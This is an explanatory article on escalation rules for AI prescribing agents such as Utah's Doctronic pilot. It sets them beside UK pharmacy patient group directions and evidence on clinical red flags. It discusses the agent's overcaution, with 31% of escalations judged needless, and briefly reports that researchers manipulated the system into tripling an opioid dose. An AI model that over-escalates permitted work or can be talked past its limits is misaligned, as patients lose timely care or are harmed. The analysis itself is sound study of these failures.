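# Writing escalation rules for AI agents with limited clinical authority

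## What does it mean to give an AI agent limited clinical authority?

An AI agent has limited clinical authority when it may carry out a defined clinical task itself, for defined patients, and must pass other cases to a clinician. Most of these agents are chatbots that question patients in ordinary language and can also operate other software, such as the system that sends orders to a pharmacy. So far, they mainly renew prescriptions. Escalating a case means passing it on, along with responsibility for the decision. Once a clinician no longer checks each case, the escalation rules determine which patients a clinician sees at all. Health services have long experience of writing such rules for nurses, pharmacists and health workers, but very little of writing them for software.

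### Advising and acting

An AI agent with limited clinical authority can act in some cases without a clinician first reviewing its decision. Most medical AI only advises. It reads a scan or drafts a note, and a clinician reviews the output and decides what to do, so a trained person can catch an error before it affects the patient.

Doctronic, a health technology company, gives a chatbot limited clinical authority to renew prescriptions for residents of Utah. Patients confirm that they are in the state and send selfies and photo ID, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). The chatbot lists their medications, asks about symptoms, other drugs and changes in medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can renew the prescription and send it to a local pharmacy; otherwise it transfers the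 patient to a doctor at the company's telehealth service, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions and changes to treatment.

In the first phase of the arrangement, a licensed physician reviews each renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the agent may send it to the pharmacist directly. The chatbot's questions and database check can stay the same, but a mistaken recommendation that the physician could have rejected in the first phase becomes an order for pills in the second. The American College of Physicians, a professional body, objected in particular to letting an AI approve renewals "without contemporaneous physician review and accountability".

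People also disagree about whether renewal is a narrow task. Utah's office calls the work routine. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, says that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their history or situation has changed. He points to the blood thinners on Doctronic's list, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that physicians also use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check on other problems, an opportunity that automated renewal could remove. If Smith is right, the agent has to learn about a change such as an ulcer before any escalation rule can apply, and the patient may not know that it matters.

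Few places grant this kind of authority. As of December 2026, Utah has gone furthest. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists five clinical pilots: three for renewals, one for mild acne and one for pelvic floor therapy. However, Utah has permitted more than the pilots have put into practice. Physicians were still reviewing every Doctronic renewal in July 2026, and the company's original term ran only to October, with any extension requiring a new decision. Two of the five pilots had not begun in early October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and the acne pilot was to start with physicians approving each prescription.

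Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes bills in Idaho and Iowa to license autonomous AI providers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said in July 2026 that it had authorised no AI chatbots. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) describes a federal bill that would let an AI count as a prescriber where a state authorises it and the FDA approves it.

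### Borrowed authority

Physicians have long let other people act on their behalf. A nurse gives a flu vaccine to someone no doctor has seen that day, a pharmacist adjusts the dose of a blood thinner from a chart, and a health worker with a few weeks' training treats a child for malaria in a village far from a clinic. They work under a delegation protocol, a written authorisation that lets a non-physician perform a defined clinical act for defined patients without a doctor deciding each case. (The British patient group direction is one legal form of it.) The physician makes the decision once for a class of patients, and the worker then decides whether each patient belongs to that class. The worker's authority comes from the physician and is limited to what the protocol covers.

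Utah's renewal pilots have a similar legal structure. Every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the physician approves it personally or through a protocol set for the AI system. Whether this is the right way to think about the agent remains open. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists "Collaborative Practice" as one possible long-term model, in which the agent works on a physician's authority, with physician collaboration and oversight. Another is "Physician Licensure", with training, a "digital residency" and continuing enforcement, which comes closer to giving the agent authority of its own. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect already granted something like a medical licence.

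A physician who delegates clinical authority to an AI agent has to say in advance which patients it may treat, whereas a licensed doctor works out the limits of her own competence case by case.

### Act, ask, refuse, escalate

A hypothetical 61-year-old patient asks an AI agent to renew her lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. If she is well and her record is in order, the agent acts by renewing the prescription. If she mentions a new tablet for her knee but can't remember its name, the agent asks for more information, since some painkillers taken with lisinopril can harm the kidneys. If she also wants oxycodone, an opioid, the agent refuses that request because Utah's pilots exclude controlled drugs. If she has started to feel faint when she stands up, the agent escalates because her dose may be too high, and changing a dose is a physician's decision.

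These responses differ in who is left to make the decision. An agent that acts has already made it, and one that asks a question still has to. After an escalation, a clinician has to make it. After a refusal, nobody will make it unless the patient finds someone else.

Refusing a request can therefore be less cautious than it looks to a programmer. If the agent turns the woman away because of her faintness and does nothing else, no one will be looking into a possible problem with her medication, and she may run out of tablets in a week or two. Refusal is right for a request that nobody should grant through this service. If the request is reasonable but the agent isn't permitted to grant it, she needs a clinician.

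A question is worth asking only if some answer would change what the agent does next. By the fifth question about the faintness, the agent is delaying a handover it should already have made, and some patients will close the chat. Asking too few questions is also a failure, because the agent is then ready to act where a physician would ask for more information. When physicians reviewing Doctronic's recommended renewals did not agree with one, they wanted additional information, such as confirmatory lab results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

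A rule can also combine these responses. For example, the agent could renew lisinopril for 30 days, so that the patient does not run out, while escalating the question of her dose. Whether a short supply is safe depends on the drug and the symptom, so the physician who writes the rule should decide that too.

### Two ways to get escalation wrong

Under-escalation is failing to pass on a case that needed a clinician. Over-escalation is passing on a case that did not. Suppose that 1,000 patients ask for renewals in a week and that 50 of them need a doctor. The agent's rules send 140 patients to a doctor and let the agent renew for the rest:

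| | Needs a doctor | Does not need a doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent escalates | 45 | 95 (over-escalation) | 140 |
| Agent renews | 5 (under-escalation) | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients who need a doctor whom the agent escalates, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients who don't need a doctor whom the agent handles itself, here 855 out of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of escalations that are warranted, here 45 out of 140, or 32%.

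The last figure tends to surprise people. The agent is right nine times in ten about both groups, and yet about two out of three patients it sends to the doctor did not need to go. The group that does not need a doctor is so much larger that a tenth of it outnumbers nine tenths of the other. If *p* is the proportion of patients who need a doctor, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

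With *p* at 5%, this gives the 32% above. In a healthier group, where only 10 in 1,000 need a doctor, the same sensitivity and specificity produce 9 warranted escalations and 99 unwarranted ones, a predictive value of 8%. A doctor who receives eleven unwarranted escalations for every warranted one has some reason to stop reading them carefully. Because predictive value depends on how many patients need a doctor, a clinic can't assume that a value measured in one group will hold in another, even if the agent's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

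Overall accuracy is misleading here. The agent in the table makes the right decision for 900 of 1,000 patients. An agent that never escalates would be right for 950, but would miss all 50 patients who needed a doctor. In a related point about Utah, the American College of Physicians argued that high agreement between the tool and its physician reviewers does not by itself show that the tool is safe to work independently.

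The opposite rule is to escalate everyone. Its sensitivity is 100%, its specificity is zero and its predictive value is 5%. If clinicians had time for everybody, every patient who needed a doctor would see one, and the agent would only do intake. But suppose one doctor has 40 hours a week for these cases and spends ten minutes on each, so she can handle 240 a week. She takes them in the order they arrive, and the patients who need her are scattered evenly through the queue. The table below compares escalating everyone with the first rule and with a more cautious rule, which catches 49 of the 50 patients who need a doctor but also escalates 285 who do not.

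| Rule | Patients escalated | Escalated, of the 50 who need a doctor | Seen that week, of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | 140 | 45 | 45 |
| More cautious rule | 334 | 49 | about 35 |
| Escalate everyone | 1,000 | 50 | 12 |

The more cautious rule has the better sensitivity, at 98%, but under it the doctor sees about ten fewer of the patients who need her. If the agent escalates everyone, 38 of the 50 patients who need her are left waiting, and the backlog grows by 760 cases a week. She could try to get through all 1,000 cases at a little under two and a half minutes each, but it is doubtful that she could review them properly at that pace. Sorting the queue by urgency would help a lot, but then the agent, or whoever does the sorting, would again be deciding who can wait.

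The first rule could still be unsafe despite these numbers. Five patients still get renewals they should not have had, and the harm depends on whether they are overdue for a blood test or have a bleeding ulcer, a difference the table does not show. Over-escalation is also bad for patients, who may wait days for a drug the agent could have renewed in minutes. In Doctronic's pilot, the reviewing physicians judged 31% of escalations overly cautious, and Utah's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. That seems reasonable while physicians review everything anyway. Once they stop, overcaution does more harm, because every needless escalation takes time that a sicker patient could have used.

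The invented table shows which patients needed a doctor. In a real clinic, somebody has to judge that, and physicians differ. According to the Utah slides, clinician reviewers agree with the AI's recommendations about as often as they agree with each other. A needless escalation is also easier to notice than an under-escalation, because it goes to a doctor. An under-escalation looks like any other renewal and may be discovered weeks later in an emergency department, or never.

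### Rules for people, rules for a model

Delegation protocols are a natural starting point for an agent's rules because they already name the patients a worker may treat and the signs that should stop the work. But they were written for trained people. A protocol can tell a nurse to refer any patient who worries her because she has seen hundreds of patients and can tell when someone looks ill rather than tired. A chatbot may have only the patient's typed answers. It might apply a listed criterion more consistently than a nurse at the end of a long shift, but still lack anything like the worry that prompts her to refer a patient.

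A model can also repeat the same mistake in every conversation that follows the same course, while a nurse with a blind spot endangers only her own patients. People will try to talk the model out of its rules, too. PYMNTS, citing The Verge, reports that within weeks of the launch, security researchers got Doctronic's system to triple a patient's opioid dose. Utah's office says that hard stops in the pilot prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation. This is somewhat reassuring, but a hard stop works only against dangers that someone anticipated.

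Machine learning offers a different approach, called deferral, which doesn't require the developer to list every dangerous answer in advance. The model can estimate how likely it is to be wrong and hold back when the estimate is too high, or the developer can train it to hand over cases in which a clinician would probably do better. Both methods produce a score, and the developer can choose a cutoff that balances missed cases against the doctor's hours, as in the tables above. But the score has to be reliable for unusual patients, about whom the model has learned least. It is therefore an open question whether rules written for trained people can govern a model, and whether the model's estimate of its own uncertainty would work better than those rules or only catch some of what they miss.

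## What does a delegation protocol for a non-physician contain?

A delegation protocol has to specify which patients are eligible, what the warning signs are, where the worker sends anyone she can't treat, and who is responsible for the arrangement. Reading one closely shows how much is left to the worker's training.

In England, pharmacists treat seven common conditions without a doctor under Pharmacy First, a service that the National Health Service (NHS) launched in January 2024. One is uncomplicated urinary tract infection (UTI) in women aged 16 to 64, meaning a bladder infection with nothing that makes it unusually risky or hard to treat. A flow chart called the clinical pathway guides the pharmacist's assessment, and a patient group direction (PGD) gives her the legal authority to supply nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic that normally needs a prescription.

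The service began with NHS England's *Supply of nitrofurantoin capsules/tablets for the treatment of Urinary Tract Infection (UTI)* (2024). Revised pathways and PGDs replaced the originals on 1 October 2025, and NHS England's *Community pharmacy advanced service specification* (2023) describes the changes as minor. The clinical criteria in the nitrofurantoin PGD barely changed. Community Pharmacy Leicestershire and Rutland's *Pharmacy First Updated PGDs and Clinical Pathways* (2025), a comparison based on the drafts, lists more inclusive wording about gender, a glossary, updated leaflet details and a corrected typing error.

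### Which patients the pharmacist may treat

The pathway starts with checks for serious illness. In *Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infection*, an online adaptation of the flow chart, the pharmacist first considers whether the woman is at risk of deteriorating, and may calculate a NEWS2 score, which combines measurements such as pulse, breathing rate and temperature. The pharmacist then checks for signs of pyelonephritis, an infection that has reached the kidneys, and for other explanations such as a sexually transmitted infection or pregnancy, before counting symptoms.

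The pharmacist checks for three symptoms: burning pain when passing urine, a new need to get up at night to pass urine, and cloudy urine. A woman with two or three of them probably has a UTI. If she describes her symptoms as mild, the pharmacist considers pain relief and self-care first; if they are moderate or severe, the pharmacist offers nitrofurantoin for three days. If she has only one, another diagnosis is equally likely, and the pharmacist refers her onward. If she has none, the pharmacist asks about other urinary symptoms, such as urgency or visible blood. If she has none of those either, a UTI is less likely.

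The PGD then sets its own criteria. The woman must consent, be aged 16 to 64, not be pregnant, have had no nitrofurantoin in the past three months, and have a lower UTI according to a separate national guide, *Diagnosis of urinary tract infections* (2007), from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). Citing the guide avoids writing out the diagnostic method in the PGD. It also means that when the agency edits the guide, as it did in July 2025, it can change who qualifies for the drug without anyone signing the PGD again.

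More than thirty exclusions follow in one long list, mostly without reasons. They fall roughly into four groups:

| Reason for excluding her | Examples from the PGD |
|---|---|
| Her symptoms may have another cause | Abnormal vaginal discharge, suspected sexually transmitted infection, menopausal symptoms |
| The infection may be severe or spreading | Kidney pain, shaking chills, fever in the past 48 hours, suspected sepsis |
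| The infection may be riskier or harder to treat | Pregnancy, diabetes, a urinary catheter, a weakened immune system, two UTIs in six months or three in twelve |
| Nitrofurantoin may be unsafe or unsuitable | Allergy, breastfeeding, known anaemia, significantly reduced kidney function |

A pharmacist can work out most of these reasons from her training, which helps when a patient's case is unusual. Someone with only the list would not know whether an exclusion was there because of the infection or the drug.

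The PGD also has cautions, which allow treatment with a condition attached. For instance, if a woman has visible blood in her urine, the pharmacist treats the UTI but tells her to seek medical attention if the bleeding continues after treatment.

Splitting the rules between two documents caused at least one mismatch. The PGD excluded women with diabetes from the start, but the flow chart did not list diabetes among its entry conditions. Community Pharmacy Surrey and Sussex's *Pharmacy First Clinical Pathways changes* (2025) records the exclusion as new to the flow chart in October 2025. For the twenty months before that, a pharmacist could follow the flow chart and offer a woman with diabetes an antibiotic that the PGD did not allow the pharmacist to supply.

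### Where she sends everyone else

Each red flag, a sign or answer that suggests serious illness, needs a destination and a degree of urgency. NHS England sets out several routes:

| What the pharmacist finds | What she does |
|---|---|
| Suspected sepsis | Refers the patient urgently to accident and emergency (A&E) |
| Signs of kidney infection, or a patient who is generally unwell without signs of sepsis | Refers her urgently to general practice or an out-of-hours service for assessment the same day |
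| Possible pregnancy, a weakened immune system or a suspected sexually transmitted infection | Refers her urgently to a prescriber, such as a GP or sexual health clinic |
| Abnormal discharge, an irritated urethra or menopausal symptoms | Refers her to a prescriber for further assessment |
| No need for an antibiotic | Gives self-care advice, a leaflet and instructions on when to seek help |

Some exclusions, such as living in a care home, have no specific referral instructions, but a general rule covers them. If a woman has urinary symptoms that need assessment and the PGD does not permit treatment, the pharmacist refers her to a prescriber instead of just turning her away.

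The routes are not perfectly consistent. For sepsis, the exclusion list specifies an ambulance, while the referral section specifies only A&E. An experienced pharmacist will call an ambulance for someone who looks gravely ill, whichever section she read, but a program that followed the text literally would have two different instructions.

A referral also needs someone to receive it. Each pharmacy must have contact details for local urgent and out-of-hours care and a written process for escalating problems, according to *Pharmacy First service* (2023, updated November 2026), a guide from Community Pharmacy England, which represents pharmacy owners.

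Payment rules can also affect escalation. Pharmacies earn £17 for a pathway consultation if it passes a "gateway point" in the flow chart. The October 2025 revision added a gateway for cases where the pharmacist sends the patient to A&E or calls 999, the emergency number. Community Pharmacy England says in its *Advance notice* that it had argued for gateway changes to match payment more closely to the work pharmacists were doing. Nothing suggests that pharmacists had been holding back sick patients for the fee. But a service that pays for treating patients and not for recognising that they need a hospital gives its workers a reason, however small, to under-escalate.

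### Two patients

Amy, a fictional 29-year-old, has had burning pain since yesterday and got up three times last night to pass urine, which is unusual for her. She has no fever, back pain, vomiting or discharge, and she had her period last week. With her consent, the pharmacist checks her GP record and finds one UTI four years ago and no relevant illness. Amy has two of the three key symptoms, they are bad enough to keep her off work, and no exclusion applies. The pharmacist supplies six 100 mg capsules, with instructions to take one every twelve hours for three days.

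She also has to tell Amy when to seek further care. Amy should seek medical advice if her symptoms don't start to improve within 48 hours, get rapidly worse at any time, or persist after the course. She should call 999 or go to A&E if she develops signs of sepsis. Once Amy leaves the pharmacy, she has to notice for herself that she needs a clinician, so the advice includes a deadline and specific signs to watch for.

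If Amy's symptoms had been milder, she and the pharmacist might have agreed to wait before using an antibiotic. Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Supply of nitrofurantoin capsules/tablets for the treatment of Urinary Tract Infection (UTI)* (2025), a national template for NHS organisations that write their own PGDs, covers what happens if she then returns. The clinician who sees her may read the notes from the first consultation but must reassess her fully, because that clinician is responsible for the new decision.

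Ruth, also invented, is 52 and has all three key symptoms. On symptom count alone, she has a stronger case for treatment than Amy. But she also has pain in her back under the ribs, and her temperature is 38.3°C. She is alert and breathing normally, with no sign of sepsis. The pharmacist supplies nothing and arranges for a GP to assess her the same day. The referral is mandatory, so the pharmacist doesn't have to decide whether Ruth has a kidney infection. It is also better for Ruth than supplying nitrofurantoin "just in case", since the drug does little for an infected kidney and could delay the treatment she needs.

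For both women, the pharmacy must notify the GP practice on the same or next working day. When the practice needs to act, the pharmacist must send a separate message marked as urgent. An ordinary notification about Ruth could sit among dozens of messages about patients like Amy, who need nothing further.

The pharmacist must record how each woman met or failed the criteria, the advice given and any referral arranged. The PGD does not require the pharmacist to confirm that Ruth saw a GP. NHS England's *Pharmacy quality scheme 2026/27 clinical services audit* checks whether records show why the patient was eligible, what the pharmacist found, why she made her decision and what she told the patient to do if symptoms didn't improve. Ticked boxes would show eligibility better than they would show the reasons for the decision.

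### The legal minimum

The law requires much less than the Pharmacy First PGD contains. In the UK, Schedule 16 (*Patient group directions*) of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 lists what every PGD must include. California has a similar document for nurses, called a standardized procedure. Section 2725 of the California Business and Professions Code defines standardized procedures as policies and protocols that administrators and health professionals, including physicians and nurses, develop together. Section 1474 (*Standardized Procedure Guidelines*) of Title 16 of the California Code of Regulations lists their required contents.

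| Element | UK, Schedule 16 | California, section 1474 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Clinical criteria for eligibility, and any excluded class of person | Circumstances in which nurses may perform the function |
| Treatment | Medicine, form, strength, dose, route, frequency, duration and any limit on quantity | Functions nurses may perform, and any specific requirements for performing them |
| Escalation | Any circumstances in which to seek further advice from a doctor or dentist; arrangements for referral | Any special circumstances in which the nurse must contact the patient's physician immediately |
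| Warnings and follow-up | Any relevant warnings; any follow-up action | No separate requirement |
| Competence | Not among the listed particulars | Any required training or experience; a method for evaluating competence at the start and afterwards |
| Supervision and setting | Not among the listed particulars | Extent of supervision; any limits on where nurses may perform the function |
| Records | Records of supply or administration | Patient records; a written record of authorised nurses |
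| Duration | Period during which the PGD has effect | A method of periodic review |
| Origin | Not among the listed particulars | A description of how the organisation developed and approved the procedure |

The British list is mostly about the medicine and the patient, and the Californian one is mostly about the nurse and her workplace. This is partly because a PGD authorises the supply or administration of a medicine, while a standardized procedure can authorise many kinds of clinical work and so may have no dose to specify.

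Both lists require a protocol to address escalation, but neither sets a standard for how well it must do so. Schedule 16 requires a PGD to state whether any circumstances call for a doctor's advice and, if so, what they are. A PGD with one vague red flag could satisfy that wording as easily as one with twenty precise ones. Neither list requires evidence that the rules catch the patients who need a doctor. California does require the organisation to describe how it arrived at the procedure. But the state's nursing and medical boards do not approve procedures in advance, according to the California Board of Registered Nursing's *An Explanation of Scope of RN Practice Including Standardized Procedures* (1995), so the quality of the rules depends largely on the people who write them.

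### Facts, cut-offs and missing information

Where possible, the PGD describes things a pharmacist can observe. For pyelonephritis, it lists pain under the ribs, new muscle pain, shaking chills, a temperature of 37.9°C or above, and nausea or vomiting. "Refer patients with pyelonephritis" would require the pharmacist to make the diagnosis she is supposed to leave to someone else. Two pharmacists are also much more likely to agree on whether Ruth has vomited than on whether her kidneys are infected.

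Observation requires suitable access to the patient and the right equipment, however. Community Pharmacy England says pharmacists may assess a UTI in person or over a good video link but not by telephone, because they may need to examine the patient or look at a urine sample. The service does not require a pharmacy to have a thermometer, although its guide suggests that owners consider one. A pharmacist without a thermometer has to apply a cut-off of 37.9°C by asking whether the patient has felt hot.

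Some of the PGD's criteria are judgements rather than observable facts. Pharmacists are expected to know what "systemically unwell" and "suspected sexually transmitted infection" mean.

Numerical cut-offs make a rule easier to apply and to check. If a pharmacy claims payment for treating a woman of 65, who is just over the age limit for the UTI pathway, the NHS may withhold the money while it investigates. But any cut-off will separate some patients who are nearly identical, such as women just under and just over 65. The Scottish equivalent, NHS Pharmacy First Scotland's *Patient Group Direction (PGD)* (2025), covers the same drug and infection in patients aged 16 and over. So the upper age limit is at least partly a choice about how much risk and work to leave with pharmacists.

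The 2025 revision narrowed some of these criteria for treatment and widened others. In the antibiotic PGDs for sinusitis, as Community Pharmacy Leicestershire and Rutland note, "10 days or more" of symptoms became "more than 10 days", so a patient who arrives on exactly the tenth day no longer qualifies. For infected insect bites, the original PGDs excluded anyone bitten while travelling outside the UK. The revised ones exclude such a patient only if there is concern about an insect-borne disease such as malaria. This should reduce over-escalation, since a wasp sting in France is no longer enough for a referral, but the pharmacist now has to judge whether there is reason for concern.

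Missing information is harder to write rules for. The English PGD excludes patients with *known* diabetes, anaemia and chronic kidney disease. This makes the rule workable in a shop with no laboratory, but it won't exclude a woman with undiagnosed kidney disease. NHS Pharmacy First Scotland's *UTI PGD assessment form* (2025) addresses this gap. The pharmacist should ideally use nitrofurantoin only if she can see a recent measure of kidney function, but she may still supply it without one if the patient has no history of kidney problems. That choice is debatable, but it was made in advance and every pharmacist can see it. Without such a rule, each worker has to decide whether to treat a missing result as a normal one.

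### Signatures, competence and expiry

NHS England's medical director, its chief pharmaceutical officer and a national specialist in infection signed the original nitrofurantoin PGD. The chief pharmaceutical officer signed a second time on behalf of the organisation. The signatures show who accepted the risk of letting pharmacists treat the whole class of patients.

The pharmacist signs as well, to confirm that she has read the PGD and is competent to work under it, and a manager then authorises her by name. The manager is also instructed to cross out unused rows on the form so that nobody can add a name later. Community Pharmacy England offers a master sheet that lets a pharmacist sign all 23 Pharmacy First PGDs and a related protocol at once. This saves paperwork, but one signature is weak evidence that she has studied all 24 documents.

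The pharmacist needs little proof of competence. Someone may assess her, or she may declare herself competent. This is tolerable because she is already a registered professional, with years of training and a regulator that can end her career. NICE's *Patient group directions*, guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, restricts the use of PGDs to named, authorised and registered health professionals. Another part of Schedule 16, in *Patient group directions* (2024), lists the eligible professions, beginning with pharmacists. Software is not a registered profession, so a British health service could not use a PGD to authorise a chatbot unless the law changed.

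PGDs also expire. The current Pharmacy First set runs from October 2025 to September 2028, with a review due in April 2027, according to NHS England's *Pharmacy First Service* (2025). An expiry date forces someone to review the rules even if nobody has reported a problem. The rules often need changing before then. Specialist Pharmacy Service published its UTI template in January 2023 and had amended it four times by January 2025. One amendment removed "flu like illness" from the signs of kidney infection, to match national guidance. Another added abnormal vaginal discharge, suspected sexually transmitted infection and urethritis as exclusions.

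That second amendment came more than a year after the template first appeared. Until then, the exclusion list did not mention abnormal discharge, even though, by the PGD's own figure, about 80% of women who have it do not have a UTI. Nurses and pharmacists using the early version had to notice the problem themselves.

### The judgement clause

A judgement clause tells the worker to refer whenever she is concerned, even if no listed criterion applies. Scottish Pharmacy First guidance is explicit that a pharmacist who is concerned should withhold supply, even when the patient meets no exclusion. The English PGD leaves the decision to supply with the individual professional and adds that PGDs "do not remove inherent professional obligations or accountability". An English pharmacist can therefore decline to supply, but she has to infer that from a general statement about her duties.

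Suppose Amy gives all the same answers, denies every symptom on the list and has a normal temperature, but she is grey, sweating and holding on to the counter. A pharmacist who followed only the inclusion and exclusion criteria could give her six capsules and send her home. The judgement clause permits the pharmacist to act on what she sees without first working out which criterion it falls under.

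The clause lets her withhold the drug from a patient who qualifies, but she may not supply it under the PGD to a patient who doesn't, however sure she is that a healthy 65-year-old has an ordinary bladder infection. It is meant to catch dangers that the PGD fails to list, even if that leads to some unnecessary referrals. The NHS does give some pharmacists wider discretion, but it requires more training first. Since October 2026, approved pharmacists with a prescribing qualification have been able to prescribe within the seven pathways without a PGD.

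The clause has drawbacks. An anxious pharmacist may refer far more patients than a confident one without either breaking the rules. If a patient is harmed because the protocol left out an important red flag, its authors can use the clause to argue that the pharmacist should have been concerned. The clause is also very hard to audit. A reviewer can check a record to see whether a pharmacist treated someone with a temperature of 38.3°C, but if the pharmacist never noticed that Amy was grey and sweating, the record will show a correct supply to an eligible patient.

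## How well do red flags and mandatory referral work in human hands?

A referral rule can fail because it picks out the wrong patients or because people don't follow it. Researchers have measured both kinds of failure in clinics, villages and telephone centres. Both the rules and the people applying them do worse than the long use of these protocols might suggest.

### Red flags for back pain

Low back pain is usually harmless, but it is occasionally the first sign of a broken vertebra, an infection or cancer. Guidelines therefore list red flags for clinicians to ask about. *Prevalence of and screening for serious spinal pathology* (Henschke et al., 2009) tested these questions on 1,172 consecutive patients with new back pain at primary care clinics in Sydney. Clinicians asked each patient 25 red flag questions and made an initial diagnosis, and researchers followed the patients for a year.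 Eleven patients (0.9%) had a serious condition, and eight of those had a fracture. But 80.4% of all patients had at least one red flag.

A clinician who referred everyone with a flag would have sent about 940 people onward to find, at most, 11 who needed it. The Sydney clinicians did not work this way. Their initial diagnoses identified 5 of the 11 serious cases and raised 6 false alarms. So they were right nearly half the time when they suspected something serious, which is far better than the list, but they missed six patients. (With only 11 cases, one more catch would have raised their sensitivity by nine percentage points. An initial diagnosis is also not quite a referral decision, since a clinician can order an X-ray on a weaker suspicion.)

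One problem is that guidelines often list flags that nobody has tested. *Red flags to screen for malignancy and fracture* (Downie, Williams and colleagues, 2013) reviewed eight guidelines, which together endorsed 26 flags for fracture and 27 for cancer. No two guidelines had the same list. The review found 14 studies, covering 53 flags, many of which hardly changed the probability of disease. Unexplained weight loss, for example, left the probability of spinal cancer below 3%. A history of cancer raised it to 7% in primary care and to 33% in an emergency department, where more patients were already seriously ill.

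Small differences in wording may matter. In one study, "prolonged" use of corticosteroids, drugs that can weaken bone, raised the probability of a fracture from 1% to 33%. In another, "corticosteroid use" raised it only to 4%. The confidence intervals, 10% to 67% and 0% to 44%, are too wide to prove that the extra word made the difference, but it would be plausible, because five years of steroid tablets can weaken bone more than a week of them. Cochrane's *Use of red flags to screen for vertebral fractures* (2023), a later systematic review, found only a few useful flags and noted that the studies often left the dose and duration of steroids unclear. Someone who copies "steroid use" into a new protocol therefore has to guess what dose and duration the evidence supports.

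Having no red flags is not very reassuring either. *Red Flags for Low Back Pain Are Not Always Really Red* (Premkumar and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 9,940 patients at a specialist spine centre and found that 64% of those with spinal cancer had none of the associated flags. *Low Back Pain in the Emergency Department* (Galliker, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of 84 flags and found none whose absence substantially lowered the chance of serious disease in general. It did find that an abscess pressing on the spinal cord was unlikely if the patient had no risk factors or a normal blood test, and that spinal cancer was unlikely if the patient had no history of cancer and the clinician did not suspect it.

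*Diagnostic Utility of Red Flags for Detecting Spinal Malignancies* (Notarangelo, Margelli and colleagues, 2025) concludes that red flags are more useful for ruling cancer in than for ruling it out. This is a problem for escalation rules, because a worker who may treat every patient without a flag is relying on the flags to rule disease out.

### Why long lists refer so many people

Most of the over-referral follows from the length of the list. Suppose a list has *n* flags, each with specificity *s*, and that any one of them triggers a referral. If the flags are independent, a well patient avoids all of them with probability *sⁿ*, so the share of well patients who trip at least one is

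1 − *sⁿ*.

If 20 independent flags are each 95% specific, a patient with none of the conditions they screen for has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of triggering at least one. If each flag is 99% specific, the chance falls to 18%.

| Number of flags | Well patients referred, each flag 95% specific | Well patients referred, each flag 99% specific |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
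| 30 | 79% | 26% |

In the hypothetical clinic, 950 of the 1,000 weekly renewal requests come from patients who don't need a doctor. If each of 20 flags were 95% specific, the list would send about 609 of those 950 to a doctor who has time for 240 patients. At 99%, it would send about 173, which leaves her time for all 50 patients who do need her. For the list to refer only 10% of the 950, each flag would have to be about 99.5% specific. Few of the back pain flags come close. Age over 50 was 66% specific in the Sydney cohort and only 33% specific at the spine centre, where it would have flagged two thirds of the patients without cancer.

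Real flags are correlated. A patient with a fever, for example, is more likely to have chills. When flags cluster in the same people, fewer people have at least one, and if every flag fired for the same patients, 20 flags would refer no more people than one. So the formula gives close to a worst case for flags that tend to occur together. It still fits the Sydney result fairly well, since 25 independent flags with a specificity of about 94% each would also pick out 80% of patients.

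Lists of red flags make sense because single signs miss most sick patients. *Reliability and validity of pediatric triage tools evaluated in Low resource settings* describes a study of individual signs of serious illness in children, in which every sign except fever caught fewer than 35% of those who needed hospital care. Adding a second sign can find some of the children the first one missed, but it also brings in more well children. Whoever writes the protocol will usually hear about a missed case but not about a hundred needless referrals, so lists tend to grow.

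### Referring above a chosen risk

A protocol can instead set a probability of disease and refer patients who reach it. The best-known example is NICE's 2015 guideline to English GPs on urgent referral, *Suspected cancer*. For most of its adult recommendations, *Suspected cancer* used a threshold of about 3%, so patients qualified for an urgent referral or scan if a symptom, or a combination of symptoms, age and test results, meant at least a 3% chance of cancer. At exactly 3%, about 32 people without cancer are referred or scanned for each person who has it.

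NICE's guideline group chose the 3% threshold by judgement, as a compromise. The earlier guideline, from 2005, had no explicit threshold, but few of its recommendations corresponded to a risk below 5%. The group wanted GPs to find cancers earlier, which meant acting on a lower risk. It also had to consider the people without cancer who would undergo worrying and sometimes invasive tests, and the number of extra patients that hospitals could see. It accepted lower risks for children and for some tests that GPs can order themselves, such as chest X-rays. Researchers can also derive a threshold from how harmful each kind of error is, a method used heavily in machine learning.

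Back pain shows how a threshold treats flags differently from a list. A flag's positive likelihood ratio is its sensitivity divided by one minus its specificity, and it tells a clinician how far to move the odds of disease when the flag is present:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio.

Downie and colleagues assumed that 0.5% of primary care patients with back pain have spinal cancer. Notarangelo and colleagues give likelihood ratios from the spine centre, and combining the two produces these rough figures:

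| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Probability of cancer afterwards | Above 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age over 50 | 1.06 | 0.5% | No |
| History of cancer | 7.25 | 3.5% | Yes |
| History of cancer and unexplained weight loss | 10.25 | 4.9% | Yes |

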